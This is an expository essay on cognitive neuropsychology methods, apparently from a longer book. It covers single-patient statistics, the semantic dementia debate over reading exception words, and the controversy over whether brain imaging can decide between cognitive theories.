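Edgar Zurif, Caramazza's co-author on the 1976 account of Broca's aphasia, disagreed with him about relying on single patients. In *The case against the case against group studies*, Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989) rejected the claim that only single patients can reveal normal function. They thought it more useful to ask how researchers should form abstractions from patients' data. In *Cognitive neuropsychology is more than single-case studies*, Robertson and colleagues (1993) even argued that group studies are the best way to investigate modularity.

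### Comparing one patient with healthy people

A researcher who studies one patient still has to show that the patient's score is unusually low. Suppose ten healthy controls average 95 per cent on a test, with a standard deviation of 3, and the patient scores 85. The patient is 3.33 standard deviations below the mean. If healthy scores follow a bell curve with exactly that mean and standard deviation, only about 1 healthy person in 2,300 would score that low.

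But ten people provide only rough estimates of both figures. John Crawford and David Howell proposed a test in 1998 that allows for this:

t = (x − m) / (s√((n + 1)/n))

Here x is the patient's score, m and s are the controls' mean and standard deviation, and n is the number of controls. The denominator combines two sources of uncertainty. Healthy people's scores vary around the true mean, with a variance of about s², and the controls' mean is an estimate of the true mean, with a variance of about s²/n. The denominator is the square root of the sum of these variances, s²(n + 1)/n.

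In the example, t is −10 divided by 3.15, or about −3.18. Researchers compare this with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, here 9, which allows for the uncertainty in s by making extreme values more likely. By this test, about 1 healthy person in 180 would score as low as the patient. The patient is still clearly impaired, but the simpler method made the score look about 13 times as rare.

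The test cannot be used when all the controls get the same score, because the formula divides by their standard deviation, s, which is then zero. Playfoot, Billington and Tree (2018), in *Reading and visual word recognition ability in Semantic Dementia is not predicted by semantic performance*, used the test to compare two patients with 23 controls, but could not apply it to common words because all the controls had read those perfectly.

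To establish a dissociation, researchers must also show that the patient's two scores differ significantly, as Crawford requires. Suppose the same patient scores 89 on a second task, for which the controls have the same mean and standard deviation. This gives a t of −1.91, which is within the normal range by the usual 5 per cent criterion. The patient counts as impaired on the first task and normal on the second, although the two scores are only 4 points apart.

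When both tasks use the same scale, researchers can test that gap by calculating the difference between each control's two scores and putting those differences into the formula. The result depends on how strongly the controls' scores on the two tasks correlate. If the correlation is 0.5, the differences have a standard deviation of 3 and the patient's 4-point gap gives a t of −1.27, which is unremarkable. If the correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 1.34 and t is −2.84, which is good evidence that the patient is worse at the first task. Tasks with different scales need a more elaborate version of the test.

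### What a series can show

Researchers need a case series to learn how a patient compares with others who have the same disorder, because even a perfect comparison with healthy people cannot show this. In a case series, they give every patient the same tests but keep each patient's results separate. Myrna Schwartz and Gary Dell set out the method's strengths and weaknesses in 2010. In their commentary, Lambon Ralph and colleagues mostly agreed, but thought Schwartz and Dell had been too generous to the single-case study. Lambon Ralph's group would now study a patient alone only if they could not find a second one like the first.

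Their example was JH, a man with phonological dyslexia whom Tree and Kay described in 2006. Several case series had found that people who read invented words badly also do badly on other tasks involving speech sounds, as the triangle model predicts. JH read invented words badly but did not do badly on the other tasks. However, on the one reading test that he and a series of 12 patients had both taken, his score of 58 per cent equalled the best in the series, and eight of the 12 scored below 33 per cent. His dyslexia may therefore have been milder than theirs. Without more tests in common, Lambon Ralph and colleagues saw no clear way to decide how serious an exception he was.

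A series can also make an association more informative. The usual objection is that one injury can damage two neighbouring components. This explanation becomes less plausible if the two abilities decline in proportion across dozens of patients, though it remains possible when a disease always spreads in the same direction.

Researchers can also find out how common a pattern is by studying a series of patients. For a 2003 study, Helen Bird and colleagues looked for people who find irregular past tenses easier than regular ones, a pattern other researchers had reported in Broca's aphasia. They screened 50 people with the disorder, and only ten showed the pattern. A report on any one of those ten could not have shown that most patients lack it.

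Series usually provide less detail about each patient. Schwartz and Dell pointed out that researchers who run a series tend to report only the tests that bear on their hypothesis, and that patients chosen by diagnosis may differ in unhelpful ways. When patients do not fit a theory, they wrote, researchers can investigate those patients more closely or redefine the group to leave them out. Dell and colleagues had redefined the group in 1997, when their model of naming errors fitted badly for patients who often gave no answer. Lambon Ralph and colleagues consider this legitimate because it makes the limits of a theory public. But excluding patients also makes the theory harder to refute, since it then has fewer patients to explain.

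Single-case researchers are also freer to follow up surprises. In *Looking back to go forward*, Cubelli and Della Sala (2017) mention the discovery that two standard tests for spatial neglect, crossing out targets on a page and marking the middle of a line, can dissociate. A researcher who assumed the tests were interchangeable would have had no reason to give both to a whole series of patients. Only 10 of the 137 research reports on people in the journal *Cortex* in 2016 concerned single cases, so Cubelli and Della Sala created a special section there to try to revive the method.

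### Does losing word meaning impair the reading of exception words?

The two methods conflicted directly over semantic dementia. The triangle model predicts that people who lose word meanings will usually develop surface dyslexia. According to the dual-route model, a reader can retrieve the pronunciation of "yacht" without knowing what a yacht is. On this account, patients might still lose both abilities, but only because the disease had damaged two separate components.

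Defenders of the dual-route model cited single patients. WLP, whom Myrna Schwartz and colleagues described in 1979 and 1980, had lost many word meanings but still read common exception words normally. In 2005 Blazely, Coltheart and Casey described EM, who had semantic dementia and a severe loss of meaning but read exception words perfectly. Weekes and Coltheart had described the opposite pattern in 1996. Their patient NW, who had a brain injury, had mild surface dyslexia but named pictures and matched words to pictures perfectly. By the traditional logic, EM and NW together form a double dissociation between knowing what words mean and reading them aloud.

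These cases were less decisive than they looked. WLP's doctors and researchers had not tested rare exception words systematically, and some years later, when WLP had lost more knowledge of meaning, WLP had difficulty even with common ones. The studies also used different tests, so a patient who showed a mild deficit on an easy test of meaning might have shown a serious one on a harder test.

Woollams, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2007), in *SD-Squared*, therefore assembled the largest series of its kind, with 100 sets of results from 51 people with semantic dementia. Every patient read the same 168 words, divided equally between common and rare, regular and exception words. The researchers measured knowledge of meaning by averaging scores for naming pictures and matching spoken words to pictures, neither of which involved reading. They then divided the sets of results into four equal groups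 by severity. The table shows the average percentage correct.

| Loss of meaning | Picture naming | Common exception words | Rare exception words | Rare regular words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70 | 96 | 75 | 94 | 82 |
| Mild to moderate | 27 | 93 | 64 | 89 | 70 |
| Moderate to severe | 14 | 83 | 51 | 81 | 84 |
| Severe | 5 | 64 | 34 | 73 | 74 |

Patients' reading of rare exception words declined most. The combined score for meaning accounted for 50 per cent of the variation in reading these words, compared with 42 per cent for common exception words and 26 per cent for regular words. For each 10 points that patients lost on meaning, they read about 6 per cent fewer rare exception words correctly. Meaning accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in reading invented words, though only 34 of the 100 sets of results included them. Invented words are at least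 as hard to read as rare regular ones, so this counts against the idea that patients simply got worse at everything difficult.

The analysis treated all 100 sets of results as independent, although 27 patients contributed more than one, so the estimates are less precise than a sample of 100 suggests. This gives little reason to doubt the association itself, which was also clear when Woollams and colleagues followed the same people over time.

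Five patients did not fit at first. MA, EB and MG read rare exception words normally despite a clear loss of meaning. WM and JP read them badly while their scores for meaning were still normal, though both had trouble with a harder naming test. Woollams and colleagues had later results for all five, by which time MA, EB and MG had developed surface dyslexia and WM and JP had deteriorated in both reading and meaning. MG's second reading test came only after a long gap, when both abilities had almost gone, so it is weak evidence about which failed first.

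Woollams and colleagues explained the differences among the five patients by how they had read before their illness. They trained five versions of the triangle network, each with a different amount of input from meaning, then gradually weakened and distorted that input. Versions trained with little of it could lose more before they began to misread exception words. On this account, MA, EB and MG had relied little on meaning when they read, while WM and JP had relied on it more than most people do.

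The networks' average scores at different levels of damage accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the patients' averages. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both sets of averages fall steadily with severity and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. The follow-up results are also a weaker test than Woollams and colleagues suggested. They argued that if their theory was right, patients like MA would not stay exceptions for long. But the dual-route model predicts the same if the disease begins in regions that support meaning and then spreads to regions that store spellings.

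### The dual-route reanalysis and the reply

Coltheart, Tree and Saunders (2010), in *Computational modeling of reading in semantic dementia*, tried to show that the dual-route cascaded model could produce the same results. They damaged its lexical route by deleting the rarest words from its store of spellings, and its non-lexical route by deleting the least used letter-to-sound rules. They created 40,200 damaged models by varying how many words and rules they deleted. For each of the 100 sets of results, they then chose the model that matched it best. When they plotted the chosen models' reading scores against the patients' scores for meaning, the graph looked much like the original, although the program has no working component for meaning.

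They proposed that semantic dementia affects reading in three phases. Patients first read normally, then develop surface dyslexia as the disease reaches the lexical route, and finally have trouble with all kinds of words as it reaches the non-lexical route too. Coltheart and colleagues also predicted each patient's score on regular words from the other two scores:

P(regular) = P(exception) + (1 − P(exception)) × P(invented)

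The reasoning is that a patient can read a regular word correctly by the lexical route or, if that fails, by the rules. A patient who reads half the exception words and 80 per cent of invented words should therefore read 90 per cent of regular words. Predictions made this way correlated above 0.92 with the patients' actual scores.

Woollams, Lambon Ralph and colleagues replied in *SD-Squared Revisited* (2010), where they applied the same equation to their own networks and got correlations above 0.90. The equation works for any theory with two partly independent ways of reading, so its success does not favour either model.

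They also found a problem with choosing the best of 40,200 models for each set of results. Semantic dementia only gets worse, but to match the later results from patients tested repeatedly, the reanalysis had to reduce the damage to the lexical route in 10 per cent of cases and to the non-lexical route in 27 per cent. For one patient, VH, the proportion of deleted words went from 45 to 34.5 and then to 46 per cent, while the proportion of deleted rules fell from 47.5 to 20 and then to 9.5 per cent. Patients' scores vary a little from one test to the next for no important reason, and choosing the best model each time made that variation look like changes in the damage.

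Each side also claimed that its model fitted the patients better. Coltheart and colleagues used the patients' scores for meaning to predict their models' reading, whereas Woollams and colleagues used the amount of damage to the networks. When Woollams and colleagues used the amount of damage for both models, their triangle networks came closer to the patients for all four kinds of real word. But the margin was too small to be a good reason for choosing one theory of reading over the other. For rare exception words, damage accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the triangle networks and 90 per cent in the dual-route models, while the corresponding figure for patients was 50 per cent.

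Neither side handled invented words convincingly. Coltheart and colleagues needed to show that patients got worse at reading them as the disease advanced, but found this only after removing five results from MA, who had developed this difficulty unusually early. Woollams and colleagues objected to the removal, then matched the patients' slightly low average by adding a suitable amount of noise to their networks. MA is also a problem for Woollams and colleagues, because they had explained her good reading of exception words by an unusually strong pathway from spelling to sound, and a person with such a pathway should have been good at reading invented words.

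The reply was stronger on whether the association could be an accident of anatomy. Coltheart and colleagues had suggested that the lexical route might depend on a region towards the back of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. In November 2002 one patient, BS, read 91 per cent of rare regular words but only 50 per cent of rare exception words. Scans four months earlier and eleven months later showed no shrinkage in that region. These results rule out one proposed location in one patient. Woollams and colleagues complained that no brain scan could refute the dual-route model itself, because it makes no claim about location.

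The triangle theorists' better evidence came from tasks other than reading aloud. In 2006 Patterson and colleagues gave 14 people with semantic dementia six tasks, including spelling, forming past tenses, recognising real objects and copying drawings from memory. Every patient did badly on the rare, untypical items in every task, and those who had lost the most knowledge of meaning tended to do worst. If reading fails because the disease happens to damage a neighbouring store of spellings, researchers must assume further coincidental damage to explain the errors in drawing and past tenses. The triangle theorists need only assume that knowledge of meaning helps people with anything that breaks the usual pattern.

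### What each side could still maintain

The exchange left little doubt that people with semantic dementia usually lose exception words as they lose meaning. Coltheart and colleagues built their reanalysis to reproduce that association, and showed that a theory in which reading aloud does not require meaning can do so, though it must assume that the disease damages more components. The two sides still disagreed about the cause. In a postscript (2010), Coltheart and colleagues listed their points of agreement and disagreement with Woollams and colleagues, which ranged from the reading system to the purpose of computer models.

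Part of the disagreement stems from the universality assumption, which holds that all readers share one functional architecture. If it is true, EM alone is enough to show that nobody needs meaning to read exception words. But if readers differ in how much they rely on meaning, EM may just have relied on it very little, and only a series of patients can show how common such people are. Woollams and colleagues, however, had inferred these differences from the same results the differences were supposed to explain. Lambon Ralph and colleagues later admitted that they had no evidence of how MA, EB and MG had read before they became ill, and that their explanation was "neither falsified nor unconditionally supported".

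Playfoot and colleagues tested the triangle account by following two more patients, JD and NJ. They measured meaning with a test in which the patient chooses which of two pictures goes best with a third, so guessing gives 50 per cent. At the first session NJ scored lower than JD for meaning but read more of the rare exception words, 88 per cent to JD's 74. If the triangle account is right, NJ relied less on meaning, so further loss of meaning should have harmed NJ's reading less than JD's. But NJ's reading of these words fell further, to 12 per cent over four sessions, while the score for meaning fell by 21 points. JD lost more on the test of meaning over five sessions but still read 50 per cent of the words at the end.

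The title of their paper says that reading in semantic dementia is not predicted by semantic performance, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two patients. NJ's last score for meaning was 52 per cent, barely above guessing, so the test could not have detected any further loss. NJ had also become worse at reading invented words and rare regular words, not just exception words, which suggests that the disease had by then affected more than meaning. Still, the triangle theorists had not predicted such a steep decline in a patient who seemed to rely so little on meaning to read.

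Stroke patients provide clearer evidence that surface dyslexia can have another cause. Playfoot and colleagues describe a 2016 study of 45 stroke patients by Jeffrey Binder and colleagues. Those who regularised more exception words did not do worse on a test of meaning, and the two kinds of error were associated with damage in different places. Binder and colleagues suggested that surface dyslexia can result either from damage that also impairs meaning or from damage further back in the temporal lobe that does not. If so, each theory may be right about some patients.

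Researchers have since tested the idea of individual differences in healthy volunteers who varied in how much they relied on meaning to read exception words. They used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the front of the left temporal lobe. How much harder this made exception words to read depended on the volunteer's reliance on meaning, as the triangle theorists had expected. This makes their explanation of MA, EB and MG more plausible. Confirming it in semantic dementia would require measuring how a person reads before the disease begins, much as Laganaro and colleagues happened to do for their stroke patient.

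## Has brain imaging decided between cognitive theories?

Coltheart asked whether brain scans had ever helped anyone choose between two theories of the mind and, if so, which scans and which theories. Woollams and colleagues later raised a similar problem when they complained that no brain scan could refute the dual-route model of reading.

### Coltheart's challenge

Coltheart (2006), in *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?*, claimed that no imaging research up to then had produced data that could "be used to distinguish between competing psychological theories". He said that proving him wrong would take two theories stated in purely psychological terms, one predicting a certain pattern of brain activity and the other predicting that this pattern would not occur, and a study showing which prediction was right. The result would have to give good reason to favour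 one theory, but it would not have to be conclusive.

This claim covers only the record so far, and one good study could overturn it. The claim that no imaging study could ever succeed is much stronger. In 2004 Coltheart described that view as the "ultra-cognitive-neuropsychological" position. Its supporters hold that facts about the brain place no limits on how the mind processes information, just as knowing a computer's hardware reveals nothing important about its software. In 2006 Coltheart did not make this stronger claim and accepted that future studies might prove him wrong.

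The journal *Cortex* published the challenge with replies from imaging researchers, and Coltheart rejected their examples one by one. Carlo Umiltà, for example, argued that attention people direct deliberately and attention captured by a sudden flash activate different brain networks, so separate cognitive systems must govern them. Coltheart replied that Umiltà could have written "brain systems" instead of "cognitive systems" without changing anything else in the paper. He concluded that Umiltà had tested a theory about the brain rather than about cognition.

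John Jonides and colleagues pointed to the finding that people use different brain regions to hold verbal and spatial information in mind. Coltheart objected that the theory of two separate memory systems did not predict this difference, and would have survived if the same regions had been active for both. He added that nobody had proposed the rival theory of a single system.

### Remembering and knowing

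Henson (2006) conceded some of Coltheart's criticisms of particular studies, but thought Coltheart expected too much of those studies. In Henson's view, a single set of data hardly ever refutes a theory, whatever method produced the data, and theories compete by gathering support over many experiments.

To make the point, Henson examined behavioural evidence that Coltheart considered decisive. Coltheart had argued that readers convert letters to sounds from left to right, because an irregular pronunciation delays them more when it comes early in a word. Henson replied that Marco Zorzi had reproduced this effect with a network that converts all the letters at once. He also countered Coltheart's single cases with early results from the Cambridge series of patients with semantic dementia.

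Henson thought brain scans could bear on psychological theories only if mental functions map systematically onto brain structures. In his weak version of this assumption, the same mental process does not produce different patterns of activity in two conditions of one experiment. In the strong version, each process corresponds to one specific network of regions, and no other process corresponds to that network. He admitted that imaging alone might never confirm either version. He compared them to the transparency assumption in work with patients, which researchers also have to judge by the success of the research that relies on it.

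The weak version is enough for what Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, called a forward inference. Researchers choose two conditions that involve different processes according to one theory but not according to its rival. If the two conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, the first theory gains support, regardless of which regions are involved.

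His main example was recognition memory. Volunteers study a list of words and later see those words mixed with new ones. When they recognise a word, they report whether they remember something specific about seeing it ("remember") or just find it familiar ("know"). According to dual-process theories, people can recognise a word through two kinds of memory, recollection and familiarity. According to single-process theories, memories differ only in strength, and people say "remember" when a memory's strength passes a higher threshold.

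In 1999 Henson and colleagues scanned volunteers during this task. The posterior cingulate, towards the back of the brain, was more active for "remember" than for "know" responses. An area in the right frontal cortex showed the reverse. The values in this table are invented but follow that pattern.

| Response | Posterior cingulate | Right frontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| "New" | 1 | 3 |
| "Know" | 2 | 5 |
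| "Remember" | 5 | 2 |

Activity rises in both areas from "new" to "know", but from "know" to "remember" it rises in one and falls in the other. This pattern is Dunn and Kirsner's reversed association, with brain areas in place of tasks. Memory strength alone cannot explain it unless activity in one of the areas both rises and falls as strength increases.

Henson required a pattern like this because weaker ones can mislead. An area may look active in one brain image and inactive in another only because the second result just missed the statistical threshold. If two areas simply change in opposite directions, a single process might be exciting one and suppressing the other.

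He and his colleagues then undermined their own conclusion. They suspected that the frontal area was active when people checked an uncertain memory, so in a second study they asked volunteers how confident they were. The frontal area was most active for low-confidence answers, whether the volunteer called the word old or new. Memory strength might therefore be a single quantity after all. Words of intermediate strength would need the most checking, so frontal activity would rise and then fall as strength increased. The proviso behind reversed association would then not hold, as can happen in the network that Kello and colleagues built.

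Coltheart cited this second study against Henson, who replied that it had produced a third theory, with one memory process and one checking process. Henson thought later studies still favoured two kinds of memory, because they had distinguished brain areas linked to recollection from those linked to familiarity after allowing for checking. The scans at least made the simplest single-process account harder to defend, but its supporters could save it by adding a process that many of them would have accepted anyway.

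### Do theories of the mind predict anything about the brain?

Page took Coltheart's side in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* (2006) and tried to explain why imaging had contributed so little. He argued that most cognitive theories make no necessary predictions about brain activity, so researchers cannot use it to choose between them. Similarly, nobody would expect measurements of volunteers' body temperature to settle a dispute about memory.

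Page asked readers to imagine a spreadsheet that lists each stage of producing a word next to the brain area responsible. The next day, its author apologises because the columns were misaligned and sends a corrected version. Page thought the correction would not change anyone's understanding of how people produce words.

Page also thought Henson's inference could lead psychologists to posit an absurd number of mental functions. High and low tones activate different parts of the auditory cortex, but few psychologists would conclude that people use different kinds of process to detect them. Henson had answered that detecting high tones and detecting low tones could count as different functions. Page replied that if the two functions differ by definition, the scan adds no evidence that they differ.

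Another of his objections applies directly to the dispute over reading. Psychologists disagree about whether people must think of a quantity to read a numeral aloud. A region that seems to represent quantity may be active during the task because the quantity comes to mind, even if reading the numeral doesn't require it. Similarly, activity in a region that supports word meaning would not show that people need the meaning of "yacht" to pronounce it. Patients who have lost word meanings provide more direct evidence on that question.

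The fMRI signal is also ambiguous. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues recorded electrical activity and the fMRI signal at the same time, and found that the signal mainly reflects the input to a region and the processing within it. It does not directly measure the output sent to other regions. Page pointed out that a region might therefore look active because other regions were suppressing it.

For remember/know experiments, he noted that Wayne Donaldson, a leading single-process theorist, had never denied that people can recollect details. Donaldson claimed that people's choice between "remember" and "know" does not show when they are recollecting. Evidence of recollection in a scan would not count against that claim.

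Page concluded that a theory detailed enough to predict brain activity would very likely predict differences in behaviour too, and behaviour is cheaper to measure. This is the weakest step in his argument, because two theories can predict almost the same choices from very different internal processes. His comparison with body temperature is also weaker than it seems, because a box-and-arrow diagram predicts nothing about reaction times either until someone adds assumptions about how long each step takes. Coltheart and his colleagues added such assumptions when they turned their diagram into a program.

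Roskies (2009), in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, argued that imaging, too, needs an added assumption to test cognitive theories. A theory stated only in psychological terms can yield predictions only about stimuli, behaviour and mental functions. Taken literally, then, Coltheart had asked for something impossible. Roskies doubted that he meant to, because he would then hardly have needed to rebut the examples one at a time. She proposed letting researchers combine each theory with a bridging principle: if two tasks activate the same brain structures, that is some evidence that they use the same mental functions, and if they activate different structures, that they use different ones.

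Coltheart had accepted that mental functions map systematically onto the brain, so Roskies thought he also had to accept that Umiltà's evidence gave some support to the idea of two attention systems. She was not persuaded by his point about replacing "cognitive" with "brain", because being able to swap a word in a sentence does not change what the original sentence is about.

She acknowledged that her principle has exceptions. The smallest volume that fMRI could then resolve was about a cubic millimetre of brain tissue, which contains roughly 100,000 neurons, so separate functions can easily share a location. Different patches of the visual cortex can also perform the same function for different parts of the scene.

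The more common such exceptions are, the less useful the principle is. Suppose that two separate systems would produce distinct patterns of activity 90 per cent of the time, and a single system would do so 30 per cent of the time. Observing distinct patterns would then triple the odds in favour of two systems. If a single system produced distinct patterns 60 per cent of the time, as Page's tones suggest it might, the odds would rise by only half.

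Roskies successfully answers the claim that imaging could never help decide between cognitive theories, provided that mental functions have some regular relation to the brain. Her conclusion that researchers had already met Coltheart's revised challenge is less convincing, because Umiltà's theories were vague and Jonides's had no serious rival.

### From brain activity back to the mind

Many imaging researchers relied on a riskier argument. When they saw activity in a region that some mental process had activated in earlier studies, they concluded that the same process was taking place. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), called this reverse inference. In one of his examples, researchers found that certain reward-related regions were more active in rats suckling pups than in rats given cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

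The argument would be valid if the region were active only during that process. Otherwise its strength depends on how often other processes activate the region too. Poldrack measured this for language and Broca's area, the part of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech. He searched a database of 3,222 comparisons from 749 papers for activity within a cube 20 millimetres wide in that area.

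| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons, or 19.1 per cent, and in 199 of the 2,353 others, or 8.5 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a task involves language (L), given activity in the area (A), is

P(L | A) = P(A | L)P(L) / [P(A | L)P(L) + P(A | not L)P(not L)]

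If a researcher initially thinks the task is equally likely to involve language or not, the two probabilities of 0.5 cancel out. The probability that the task involves language, given the activity, is then 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085), or about 0.69. The activity multiplies the odds by about 2.3, which statisticians conventionally regard as weak evidence.

Researchers tend to use reverse inference when they did not design the task to involve the process, so the starting probability that the process is involved is often lower. If it is 0.2, the activity raises it only to about 0.36. In the database, most of the comparisons that activated Broca's area were not classified as involving language.

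Activity in a smaller region is stronger evidence. It multiplied the odds by 4.5 when the region was a cube 4 millimetres wide, but by only 1.7 when the cube was 40 millimetres wide. The calculation also depends on how the database classified each task. Volunteers may silently name things during a task that nobody labelled as language, in which case the counts understate how specific the area is to language. Poldrack thought that powerful reverse inferences would have to wait for a much more detailed catalogue of mental processes. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) later described efforts to build one, along with statistical methods for classifying mental activity from brain scans.

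Reverse inference works better when the brain regions are highly selective. *How fMRI Can Inform Cognitive Theories* (Mather, Cacioppo and Kanwisher, 2013) cites a 1999 experiment that Kanwisher worked on. Volunteers saw a transparent face on top of a house, with one of the two moving, and sometimes had to attend to the motion. The experiment tested whether attention selects places, features or whole objects. If it selects places, both pictures should benefit, since they were in the same place. If it selects features, only the motion should benefit.

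When volunteers attended to the motion of a house, activity increased in the brain regions that respond to motion and to houses, relative to the region that responds to faces. This supports the theory that attention selects whole objects. The three theories describe the mind without referring to the brain, and the results could have counted against any of them. If researchers are allowed to use bridging assumptions, this experiment comes closer to meeting Coltheart's challenge than the examples he rejected in *Cortex*.

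### How many studies tested a theory?

Such experiments were uncommon. *Using functional neuroimaging to test theories of cognition* (Tressoldi and colleagues, 2012) surveyed imaging studies published in eight journals between 2007 and 2011 to find out how many had evaluated a theory of cognition. Umiltà and Coltheart, who had disagreed in 2006, both worked on it. According to Mather and colleagues, the survey found that 89 per cent of the studies aimed to locate a process in the brain and 11 per cent aimed to test a theory. Tressoldi and colleagues judged that about half of the second group had committed a "consistency fallacy", which leaves five or six studies in every hundred that aimed to test a theory and avoided the fallacy.

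Coltheart (2013), in *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?*, explained that researchers commit the fallacy when they present a result as support for a theory merely because the two are consistent. They also need to show that the experiment could have produced a result that contradicted the theory. Page had described a similar problem with a review of word-production research. The reviewers interpreted all the scans using one model, so no pattern of activity could have counted against it.

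By 2013 Coltheart accepted that researchers could test a cognitive theory with scans if they added explicit proposals about how the mind relates to the brain. The test's success would depend on how plausible those proposals were. This is close to what Roskies had asked for, and it narrowed the dispute considerably. In the same journal issue, John Wixted and Laura Mickes argued in *On the Relationship Between fMRI and Theories of Cognition* that some cognitive theories make clear predictions about brain activity and that fMRI is often well suited to testing them.

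Coltheart's rule is a good defence against theories whose supporters could count any result as a success. But it is too strict if it requires a result that one theory rules out. Suppose a result has an 80 per cent chance under one theory and a 20 per cent chance under another. The result is consistent with both theories, but observing it still multiplies the odds in favour of the first by four.

Mather and colleagues also doubted that behavioural research had a better record. They cited a review of 13 prominent controversies in psychology that began between the 1950s and the early 1980s. Only one had been clearly resolved, and the decisive evidence came from neuroimaging. The review shows how slowly theories are abandoned, but the comparison is unfair to behavioural research. Controversies become prominent partly because they are hard to settle, whereas Tressoldi and colleagues surveyed ordinary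 papers.

### Examples or averages

The best candidate for an imaging result that distinguished two established theories is about how people sort things into categories. According to exemplar theories, people decide whether an unfamiliar animal is a dog by comparing it with particular dogs they remember, while in prototype theories they compare it with a mental summary of a typical dog. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* describes a longstanding debate between the two.

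Evidence from patients had seemed to favour prototypes. *An ERP Analysis of Recognition and Categorization Decisions in a Prototype-Distortion Task* cites at least three studies in which people with amnesia sorted new patterns much as healthy people did, but could only guess which patterns they had seen during training. They seemed to have learned a category without remembering the examples. But this is a single dissociation, and a faint memory of the examples might be enough to sort new patterns but not to recognise old ones.

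People's choices alone often don't distinguish between the theories, as an invented example shows. Each object has four features, written as ones and zeros. People learn that 1110, 1101 and 1011 belong to category A, and that 0001, 0010 and 0100 belong to category B. The prototypes are 1111 for A and 0000 for B. Suppose identical objects have a similarity of 1, and each feature on which two objects differ multiplies their similarity by 0.2.

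| Object | Match to A's examples | Chance of choosing A | Match to A's prototype | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 (new) | 0.60 | 96% | 1.00 | Over 99% |
| 1110 (studied) | 1.08 | 93% | 0.20 | 96% |

An object's match to A's examples is the sum of its similarities to all three. The chance of choosing A is the match to A divided by the sum of the matches to A and B. Both theories predict that people will nearly always put the two objects in category A, but they differ on which object matches A better. It is the studied object if people compare objects with examples, and the new object if they compare them with a prototype. A measurement that tracked the strength of the match could therefore separate the theories, which people's choices barely distinguish.

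Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love used this approach in 2013. They taught volunteers to sort objects into two categories and fitted both kinds of model to the volunteers' choices. The two models explained the choices about equally well. For each model, the researchers then calculated how closely each object should match what the volunteer had stored, and compared those values with patterns of brain activity. The activity agreed better with the exemplar model.

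This method, called model-based fMRI, requires researchers to assume that some aspect of brain activity varies with the strength of the match, but not to predict where. Page had expected that theories precise enough to make predictions about the brain would already differ in their predictions about behaviour. In this case their behavioural predictions hardly differed, so the scans provided evidence that was missing from the choice data.

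The result did not settle the wider debate. Blank and Bayer (2022), in *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, used dot patterns from a single category. Activity in visual areas fitted both the prototype and exemplar models, activity in parietal areas fitted the prototype model, and activity in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, fitted the exemplar model. Earlier studies with two categories, however, had linked the hippocampus to prototypes. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, a 2026 study of autistic adolescents, found four clusters of activity that fitted the prototype model and one that fitted the exemplar model.

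People may well use both methods, depending on the task and how much they have learned. But searching the whole brain makes it easier to find support for both theories, since each needs only one area that fits it. Mack and colleagues' comparison was more informative because one model could do better than the other overall.

### Is there a component only for reading?

Price offers a different kind of success for imaging. Dual-route theorists propose that readers have a store of written words, and many psychologists have assumed that some stage of recognising print is used only for reading. If so, imaging might find a region that responds when people read words aloud but not when they name pictures. Price reports that in 25 years of research, which included more than 50 experiments on reading, she never found such a region.

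The most likely candidate was a region on the underside of the left hemisphere that many researchers call the visual word form area. Price and colleagues found that it responded more when people named objects than when they read. High-resolution scans showed activity for both tasks in the same place.

Damage to this region can nevertheless harm reading much more than object recognition. Price suggests that a patient can often recognise an object from its general shape, but can't do the same with words because so many look alike. People with pure alexia also tend to be slow or inaccurate with objects and colours when tested thoroughly. On this account, the deficit looks selective because of what the rest of the brain can still do, much as the injured fruit picker in Chater's example can switch to the other hand.

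Finding a region used only for reading would have counted against Price's view, so her evidence did test it. But not finding one is weaker evidence against a reading-only component because, as Price accepts, neurons dedicated to print could be mixed with others in a shared region, or reading could depend on a distinctive combination of regions or connections. In 2023 Minye Zhan and colleagues scanned at a resolution of 1.2 millimetres and found several small patches in the visual word form area that were highly selective for reading. Price's conclusion about whole regions may therefore not hold at a finer scale.

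Price also argues that imaging has revealed processes missing from the diagrams. She and her colleagues presented people with eight kinds of visual and sound stimuli, including words, invented words and pictures, and used two tasks with each. They found four areas that responded differently from one another in the left supramarginal gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain. One was most active when people read or repeated real words, and no component in the usual reading models explained why. They proposed that this area combines what people know about whole words with what they can work out from smaller parts.

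Price and her colleagues devised that proposal to fit the scans, so it is a starting point for further tests. Price warns that different researchers give the same region different labels according to their interests. She concludes that a mental function can involve several brain regions and that a region can serve several functions.

If Price is right, the strong version of Henson's assumption is false. Her work also gives reason to doubt the weak version. She reports that people can turn the same printed word into speech through different neural pathways, and that healthy readers vary in which pathway they favour. If readers also switch pathways between two conditions, a difference in brain activity need not mean that a new kind of mental process has begun.

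### How reliable are the scans?

All these arguments assume that the reported activity is real, but for years many imaging studies gave only weak evidence that it was. A scan may contain 100,000 small volumes of brain. If researchers test each one and accept results that had a 1 in 1,000 probability of occurring by chance, they should expect about 100 false positives. Yarkoni (2010) warned that such errors were common. Samples were also small. Henson's maps of "remember" and "know" responses, for example, came from 11 volunteers.

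*Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* (Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues, 2014) noted that researchers, mainly trying to locate functions in the brain, had published more fMRI studies in the previous four years than in the 17 years before that. In 2016 Anders Eklund and colleagues tested popular software on scans of resting people, where it should have found no response to a task. With some common settings, up to 70 per cent of analyses produced false positives, instead of the intended 5 per cent. In a 2020 study, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same scans and reached noticeably different conclusions.

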